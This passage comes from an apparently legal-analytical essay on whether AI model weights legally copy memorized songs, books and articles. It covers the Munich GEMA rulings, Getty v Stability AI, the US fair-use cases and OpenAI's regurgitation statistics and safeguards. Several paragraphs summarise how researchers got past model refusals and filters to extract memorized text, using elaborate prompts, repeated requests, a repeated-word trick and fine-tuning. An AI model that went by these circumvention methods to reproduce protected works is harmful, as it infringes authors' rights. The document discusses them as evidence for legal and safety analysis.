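In the OpenAI case, the court had described memorization as the complete transfer of training data into the parameters. It now held that the parameters need to contain only part of a work's content to count as a copy, and that the copy can be inexact, because audio models discard detail by design. It again compared the weights with JPEG and MP3 files. Sag's objection to that comparison is weaker here because the court examined the six songs one by one.

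LG München I (2026) ordered Suno to stop copying the songs for training in the United States, reproducing them within the model in Germany, offering such a model in Germany, and reproducing them in outputs. The fines again go up to €250,000 per violation. To prohibit the training in the United States, the court had to apply American law and reject a fair use defense. It did not decide whether the weights are also a copy under American law.

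The court went further than before on the mining exception, holding that it doesn't cover any training on protected works if current technology cannot prevent memorization. It also noted that not all models memorize their training data. The judgment was not yet final in August 2026, and Suno could appeal to Munich's Higher Regional Court.

### Stable Diffusion in London

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Press Gazette, 2025). It kept a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an infringing copy that someone made elsewhere. Getty reasoned that making Stable Diffusion's weights would have infringed copyright if Stability AI had done it in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images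 v Stability AI*).

The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that an "article" under the law can be intangible, such as a file of weights. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it contains a copy or once did. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* quotes her finding that the weights of Stable Diffusion "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". Stability AI had stored copies of photographs to train the model, but this was irrelevant to what the finished weights contained. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) summarizes her view that the weights are learned patterns and features and do not contain the photographs' visual information.

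Getty won part of its trademark claim because Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with Getty's trademarks as watermarks. This doesn't show that the model memorized any particular photograph, since we would expect it to learn a mark that appears on a great many training images.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal and, according to Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026 with Getty appeal*, acknowledged that the Court of Appeal might disagree with her on secondary infringement. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported that the hearing was scheduled for November 2026. The Court of Appeal has not yet ruled.

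### Why the courts disagreed

The evidence in the Munich and London cases was quite different, although PPC Land describes the rulings as two readings of the same technical question. GEMA showed the Munich court outputs in which anyone could recognize the songs, so the judges never had to decide whether training on a work makes a model a copy even if the work can't be recovered. In London, Mills & Reeve explain, Getty argued that the link between the training images and the weights was enough to make the model a copy, so its argument did not depend on recovering a photograph from the model.

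The kind of model matters too, though less than it may seem. Stable Diffusion's weights are far too small for it to have memorized most of its training images. Song lyrics are easier to memorize because they are short and the same words appear on many websites. But Stable Diffusion's method of gradually turning random noise into a picture doesn't rule out memorization. Suno's generator also has a diffusion component, and the Munich court found that it had memorized six songs.

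The legal claims also differed. The German right covers reproduction in any form, and OpenAI's and Suno's models were on servers in Germany. Getty needed an infringing article imported into the UK. Taylor Wessing (2026) point out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion could meet this requirement, because the weights behind the web version stayed on servers abroad. Even so, both courts had to decide whether the works were in the weights. Since the London judge accepted that weights can be an article, better evidence of a stored photograph might have changed the result.

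The two courts still disagree about what storing means. On Mills & Reeve's reading of the London judgment, a model may produce pictures almost identical to its training images without storing those images. The Munich court treated the model as a reproduction because it could produce a recognizable copy. The Munich view makes more technical sense, since details that the prompt didn't supply must have come from the weights. Whether Stable Diffusion can produce recognizable copies of any of Getty's photographs is a separate, factual question.

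### A model that contains a text and always refuses

Neither court dealt with such a model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o recited lyrics when asked, and Suno's generator eventually produced the tunes.

Under the Munich reasoning, refusal probably wouldn't stop the model from being a copy. In the OpenAI case, the court said GEMA's simple prompts served only to prove memorization. In its own case, Suno argued that a copy must be in a stable state that people can locate and play back repeatedly. The court answered that the model met this test for anyone with full access to its parameters, and that the law doesn't require repeatable playback anyway. A company with full access to its own model can switch off a filter or fine-tune away a refusal, even if its customers can't.

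One sentence in the OpenAI judgment gives companies a counterargument, because it refers to a model that can generate *probable* sequences reproducing the lyrics. If refusal training only makes a model unlikely to start a song, the lyrics are improbable after a request but still probable after the first line. The court had no reason to decide which probability matters, because GEMA's requests had produced the lyrics.

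The other claims would be weaker against a model that always refuses. GEMA would have no infringing output to complain about. Suno was also liable for offering its model, even without proof that customers had retrieved the songs. But Conventus Law notes that this liability depended on both the model having memorized the songs and the songs appearing in response to open-ended prompts. A model that always refuses would meet only the first condition.

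Refusal would also make memorization much harder to prove. GEMA asked simple questions and compared the replies with the originals, a method that fails if the model refuses every request. More elaborate prompts could get past the refusal, as Ahmed and colleagues did when they extracted *1984* from Claude, but the company would say that the user had provoked the output. That is a reasonable argument about who is responsible, but it doesn't explain how Orwell's text got into the reply when the prompt supplied only the opening. The court also mentioned statistical measures based on the probability a model assigns to each word, but outsiders can use these only if the company provides the probabilities. Neither Munich case decided whether a court would order a company to do so.

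In London, too, a refusal would make little difference, because the judge asked what the weights contained. A publisher with evidence like the long passages extracted from books could argue that its case falls outside her ruling, which concerned a model that "does not store or reproduce" the works. The company could reply that even when a model reproduces a whole chapter, it does so from learned patterns. Her ruling doesn't explain how an English court should decide whether a model stores a work or only learned patterns when it can output hundreds of consecutive words.

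Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to take a functional approach and treat a model as containing a copy only if extracting the work is straightforward. Under that test, a strong enough refusal could change the legal status of weights that still contain the text. They consider this outcome the most likely under current law but unsatisfying as policy. Courts would also need to define "straightforward". GEMA's 176 identical prompts for "Atemlos" were tedious but required no skill, while getting past Claude's refusals took a method few readers would know.

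It is also unsettled how a company could comply with an order to stop storing a work. If OpenAI trained a model to refuse all requests for the nine lyrics, GEMA would have to prove that the model still stored them, and the court has not decided who should bear the cost of finding out. Conventus Law notes that only enforcement proceedings will show whether the injunction against Suno covers versions later than 3.5 and 4.

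The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the meaning of reproduction for all EU countries, but it may not do so soon. Its first case on generative AI, a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google over Gemini, includes questions about training. On November 3, 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court, recommended that it refuse to answer them. One reason was that nothing shows Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Szpunar discusses trained models anyway, but warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The Court often follows such opinions (Cornelißen, *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026). If it does so here, it will leave open whether a model's weights are a copy until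 a later case.

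## The United States cases: blocked outputs, rare outputs and fair use

No American court has yet decided whether a model's weights are a copy of a memorized text, according to Lemley and Cooper. Judges have rejected the broader claim that a model infringes simply because a company trained it on copyrighted works. The American cases mostly depend on fair use, which excuses copying that would otherwise be unlawful. Refusals and filters can help a company win on fair use even if they leave every memorized passage in the model.

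The defendant has to prove fair use, and the judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant used, and the effect on the market for it. Safeguards are relevant to all but the nature of the work. A company that blocks reproduction can argue that its purpose was to generate new text and that its customers don't get a substitute for the work. The amount used is harder to defend, because developers usually copy whole works to train a model. But in its 2015 Google Books decision, the federal appeals court in New York held that the amount the public can see matters more than the amount copied.

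### Bartz, Kadrey and the Copyright Office

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup took for granted the authors' claim that Anthropic's models had memorized their books almost word for word. But the authors did not claim that Claude had given any user an infringing copy. Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and its users, which Alsup compared to Google's limits on the snippets it shows from scanned books. He added that the authors would have had a different case if users had received infringing text, and that they could still bring one if that happened. (He ruled against Anthropic over the pirated books in its library, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion.)

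Alsup had already assumed memorization, so further proof of it would not have changed his reasoning, but proof that the text was getting past the filter might have. About two months after his ruling, Ahmed and colleagues began an experiment that extracted nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Anthropic's own interface.

In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria relied on tests of what Llama could output. Meta had taken measures to stop the model from reciting training text, and its expert got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to force recitation. Chhabria concluded that this was too little to matter. But Cooper and colleagues calculated from the weights that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. Both results can be true, because the calculation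 counted short passages that the model would rarely produce, but the tests described in the ruling were a poor guide to how much of Coates's book the weights contained.

The US Copyright Office took a similar view of safeguards in a May 2025 report on AI training. It advised that the amount copied should count less against a developer that effectively limits its model's ability to output protected text. The Office did not treat such limits as proof that the model did not contain the text. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining regurgitation* that the same report cites Cooper and Grimmelmann for the point that a sufficiently specific learned pattern is itself memorized training data.

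A fair use defense can also fail because of what a model outputs. Lee (2025), who agrees with both June rulings, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a transformative purpose might not be enough if a model routinely produced infringing outputs. Blocking those outputs doesn't guarantee that the defense will succeed, either. Authors in the OpenAI litigation argue that chatbots will flood the market with competing books, and a filter that blocks copied passages doesn't stop a chatbot from writing a new novel. Chhabria thought this kind of harm could defeat fair use in other cases, although the plaintiffs before him had not proved it.

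### The Times's examples and OpenAI's safeguards

The main American case now is In re OpenAI, which combines lawsuits by authors and news publishers before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. It covers OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini.

OpenAI replied to the examples in the Times's complaint in a January 2024 blog post. OpenAI said the Times seemed to have manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts, and that the articles were old and had spread to other websites. The News Plaintiffs (2026) quote the post's phrase "a rare bug" against OpenAI.

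OpenAI's reply is relevant to how often an ordinary reader would see such outputs, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4 could supply the paragraphs after an excerpt without having memorized them. If an article has spread to many websites, that only makes memorization more likely.

It would also help to know how many attempts each example took. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI was still asking the court to make the publishers hand over the prompts and outputs behind the Times's examples. A thousand failed attempts would show that such outputs are rarer, but a long verbatim continuation would still be just as strong evidence of memorization.

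OpenAI gave a fuller account of its safeguards in September 2026, when it asked Stein to rule in its favor without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the authors' case, describes four:

- **Deduplication.** OpenAI removes repeated passages from its training data. It began doing this by 2019 and later extended it to near-copies and frequently quoted phrases.
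- **Training settings.** It avoids reusing an excerpt until the model has trained on the rest of the dataset, and uses standard techniques that discourage a model from fitting individual examples too closely.
- **Refusal training.** It trains models to recognize and refuse requests for copyrighted text.
- **An output filter.** A Bloom filter checks text as the model generates it. OpenAI can't check every output against all its training data, so it ran tests to find the sequences most prone to regurgitation and put those in the filter's index.

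Only deduplication and the training settings reduce what a model memorizes. The filter's design also shows that OpenAI knew some training text was at particular risk of appearing in the model's output.

OpenAI writes that a model "does not store any particular excerpt of training data during pretraining", but accepts that a model can encode specific sequences and sometimes complete a memorized passage verbatim. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) cites an OpenAI presentation according to which the training objective made the models "want to regurgitate" their training text.

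### 24 conversations in 20 million

OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation. The figure appears in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the news cases, which has the same title as its filing against the authors. OpenAI used the figure again in an October 23 brief, summarized in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The rate is

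24 / 20,000,000 = 0.0000012 = 0.00012%

or about one in 833,000 conversations. By OpenAI's account, the other side's experts also found very low rates:

| Whose expert | Case | Rate | About one conversation in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News | 0.00012% | 833,000 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | News | 0.00011% | 909,000 |
| Ziff Davis | News | 0.00002% | 5 million |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | News | 0.000008% | 12.5 million |
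| The Intercept | News | 0.000002% | 50 million |
| OpenAI | Books | 0.00007% | 1.4 million |
| The authors | Books | 0.00003% | 3.5 million |

These rates don't all come from the same sample, since a rate of one in 50 million would amount to less than one conversation in a sample of 20 million. Some of the differences presumably also reflect how many articles each publisher owns.

The longest verbatim passages that OpenAI cites from the news searches were 29 and 43 words long. In the book cases, its expert found 14 instances, only two of them longer than 32 words (67 and 122). Many of these passages are shorter than the usual minimum for extraction, about 37 words. Even if the models produced all of them from memory, they would not give a reader a usable copy of a book.

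If the 20 million conversations were a random sample, a count of 24 would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 15 to 36 per 20 million, so the outputs would be rare even allowing for sampling error. But a rare event can still happen often in a product with so many users. At OpenAI's rate, 10 billion conversations would include about 12,000 instances.

The rate is an estimate of propensity in a product with its safeguards on. It combines several quantities:

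rate = (share of conversations that invite recitation) × (chance that the model recites) × (chance that the filter lets it through)

In a hypothetical example, 20,000 of the 20 million conversations include a request for the text of an article. One model has memorized many articles and recites in response to 12% of these requests, or 2,400 times. Its filter blocks 99% of the recitations, so users receive 24 copies. Another model has memorized almost nothing and recites in response to 0.12% of the requests. It has no filter, so users also receive 24 copies. Both products deliver copies in 0.00012% of all conversations, although the first model contains far more of the articles.

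OpenAI says the rate is low because people don't use ChatGPT to get old news articles and because its models refuse such requests. Low demand could keep the rate low even if a model would recite any article on request, and a model that refuses may still have the articles in its weights. So even if OpenAI's explanation is right, the rate doesn't show how much the models have memorized.

Some copied passages in the logs may come from web pages that ChatGPT fetched while answering, rather than from its weights. Rijo points out that these passages look the same to the user as memorized ones. Counting verbatim passages therefore doesn't even give a minimum for memorization unless someone checks where each one came from.

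Older logs give a rough view of the filter's effect. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced its regurgitation filter. Adding the 20 million gives 108 million, the size of the sample in which the authors' side found 31 instances. If that sample combined the two sets, copying was already rare before the filter, perhaps because few users asked for copies or because the models refused. This is only a hint, since the two sides' experts may have counted differently and the older logs may not be a random sample.

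### Tests that tried to force the text out

The parties' other experiments are better evidence about the weights. OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly selected articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. When he used more than 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 other works, ChatGPT reproduced 2.3% of their text on average.

Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used over 250 million prompts, models that OpenAI doesn't offer to the public, and settings available only through the developer interface. According to OpenAI, they got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of their clients' articles, and these copies contained on average less than 4.4% of an article's text.

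Those percentages are small, but the publishers have identified more than 10.8 million works, so 2.6% could mean over 200,000 articles. Some of the partial copies may be too short to prove memorization, and a negative control would help identify coincidental matches. Still, the experts could hardly have found this many matches if the models had memorized none of the archive.

In the book cases, an expert for the authors used more than 5.3 million prompts, almost all of which gave the model a passage and told it to continue verbatim. His longest result was 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*, about fifty times the usual minimum for extraction and easily enough to prove that the model had memorized that passage. OpenAI stresses that this is only 0.62% of the novel, but that percentage covers only the longest stretch. It doesn't measure how much of the novel he recovered in total,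 let alone how much the model contained.

OpenAI also compares the publishers' 4.4% with Google Books, where the plaintiff authors lost even though their researchers recovered 16% of a book. The comparison is reasonable as an argument about how much text is available to the public, but weaker as an argument about storage, because Google had complete scans of the books.

### The dispute over the sample

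The publishers say the 20 million conversations are not a fair sample. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on them and to find that ChatGPT's logs include, or would have included, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation.

The publishers originally requested 120 million conversations, but OpenAI argued that searching so many would be too costly. They say they later learned that OpenAI already had tools for searching large sets of logs. They also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations and compressing tens of billions more into an unsearchable form, in some cases after Wang had ordered it to preserve them. More than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample disappeared before OpenAI handed it over, and OpenAI replaced them. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error.

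The replacements alone probably didn't hide a common problem. If 1.73 million of the original conversations were missing, and regurgitation occurred in them at 100 times OpenAI's rate, they would have contained about 208 instances. The original sample would then have had around 230, or one in 87,000 conversations. That is nearly ten times OpenAI's rate but still rare.

Deletions outside the sample are harder to assess. They included conversations that users had erased and others from ChatGPT's temporary mode. Someone trying to get around a paywall might be more likely than other users to delete the conversation, but nobody can check this without the missing logs. The publishers also say that OpenAI destroyed nearly all the logs from its developer interface and claims to have no control over those of business customers. If so, the 0.00012% figure covers only consumer ChatGPT.

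Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the court that the publishers conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, might support their claim of verbatim copying. The later count of 24 suggests that most of these did not meet OpenAI's expert's standard for a verbatim copy, so the rate also depends on how a copy is defined.

The sanctions dispute has delayed the publishers' claims about ChatGPT's outputs. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers' September motion sought a judgment on outputs only against Microsoft, because they thought it was too early to seek one against OpenAI before the court ruled on sanctions. Against OpenAI, they sought judgment on how it acquired the articles and trained on them. A low regurgitation rate isn't a direct defense to those claims, though OpenAI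 uses it to argue that the training was fair.

As of November 2, 2026, Stein had not ruled on fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Realistic outputs or ease of extraction

In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) tells Judge Stein that courts should decide whether a use is transformative based on a model's outputs "under realistic conditions". He formally supports neither side, although OpenAI has quoted him among the filings that favor its position. Sag argues that copying inside a machine does not replace an author's work if it never communicates the author's expression to a new audience. He would still find such copying unfair if it significantly harmed the market.

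Under this approach, the conversation logs matter more than 250 million prompts sent to models that the public can't use. That makes sense for measuring lost sales, because readers can't replace a newspaper subscription with text that OpenAI never releases to them. But realistic conditions can change even if the model doesn't, because an extraction method that only specialists use today could become a free program that anyone can run.

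In September 2026, the US government also told Stein that he should assess training and outputs as separate uses and address infringing outputs through remedies aimed at outputs, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. If Stein agrees, a failed filter could make OpenAI liable for the text it let through without making the training unlawful. OpenAI would also find it harder to defend its training by pointing to a good filter, because that argument treats outputs as relevant to whether training is lawful.

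Lemley and Cooper address a different question, whether the model itself is a copy. Their test is whether extracting a work is straightforward. They argue that the statute and earlier cases give little guidance on an object that might or might not produce a work when someone uses it. Lemley discloses that he previously represented defendants in several of these cases, including Bartz and Kadrey, but had no clients as of July 2026.

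*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that many extraction studies fail to distinguish memorization, a technical property of a model, from copying in the legal sense. Even if a court accepts that a model has memorized a book, it must still decide whether the law treats the model as a copy of that book. One way to decide is to test how easily someone can extract the text.

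### The model or the whole product

A test based on how easily text can be extracted has to specify who is extracting it, since a ChatGPT user has much less access than a customer who can fine-tune the model or an OpenAI engineer who can run it without a filter. GPT-4o may not count as a copy of a novel it has memorized if the court considers only ChatGPT, but it may well count as one if the court considers what OpenAI can do with the weights.

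The problem is even clearer if someone steals the weights. While they are on the company's servers, a filter might make extraction difficult enough that the model isn't a copy. The same file would become a copy once the thief ran it without the filter. An ordinary file, such as an electronic book, is still a copy even if a password stops nearly everyone from opening it.

I think safeguards are more relevant to whether a use is fair than to what counts as a copy. Google Books is a precedent for this approach. Google plainly had copies of the books, so the court asked whether their purpose, the limits on what users could see and the effect on sales made them fair. Alsup similarly assumed in Bartz that the weights contained the books, then considered what reached users. This approach lets a court count an effective filter in a company's favor while recognizing that the filter doesn't change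 the weights.

Google's safeguards also had to protect the scans from theft. The authors argued that hackers could steal them and distribute whole books. The court accepted that an unreasonable risk of such theft could weigh heavily against fair use, but found that Google kept the scans on well-protected computers that were cut off from the public internet.

Liu and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, apply this reasoning to language models. They argue that a company's fair use defense is weaker if its safeguards don't securely protect the works stored in the weights. Their fine-tuning experiments are their main evidence that the safeguards are insecure.

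A hacker would have had to break into Google's computers to get the pages it withheld, whereas OpenAI, Google and others sell fine-tuning as a service. Google's display limits were also firmer than a refusal. No number of searches would reveal the withheld pages, but repeating a request can get past a refusal.

The analogy is weaker in another respect, because a thief who took Google's scans would have had complete, readable books. Liu and colleagues mostly recovered scattered fragments, which are a poor substitute for buying a novel. The risk is more serious for the few books that a model can recite at length, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with *1984*. A court could reasonably find the same safeguards adequate for one author's book and inadequate for another's.

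Safeguards may also fail years after a company trains the model. If a model counted as a copy only when people could easily extract memorized text through the product, ChatGPT's model might have become a copy in 2023, when researchers found the repeated-word trick. It might then have stopped being one when OpenAI blocked the trick, perhaps without changing the weights.

Fair use can deal with this more sensibly, because a court can ask whether the company's precautions were reasonable, how much text reached users and how quickly the company responded. Bartz left authors free to sue over infringing outputs that appeared later, and the government's proposal would also leave such failures to a separate claim. In that claim, an author could seek compensation for the copies users received and an order blocking further copies. To have the text removed from the model as well, the author would probably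 need a court to rule on the weights themselves.
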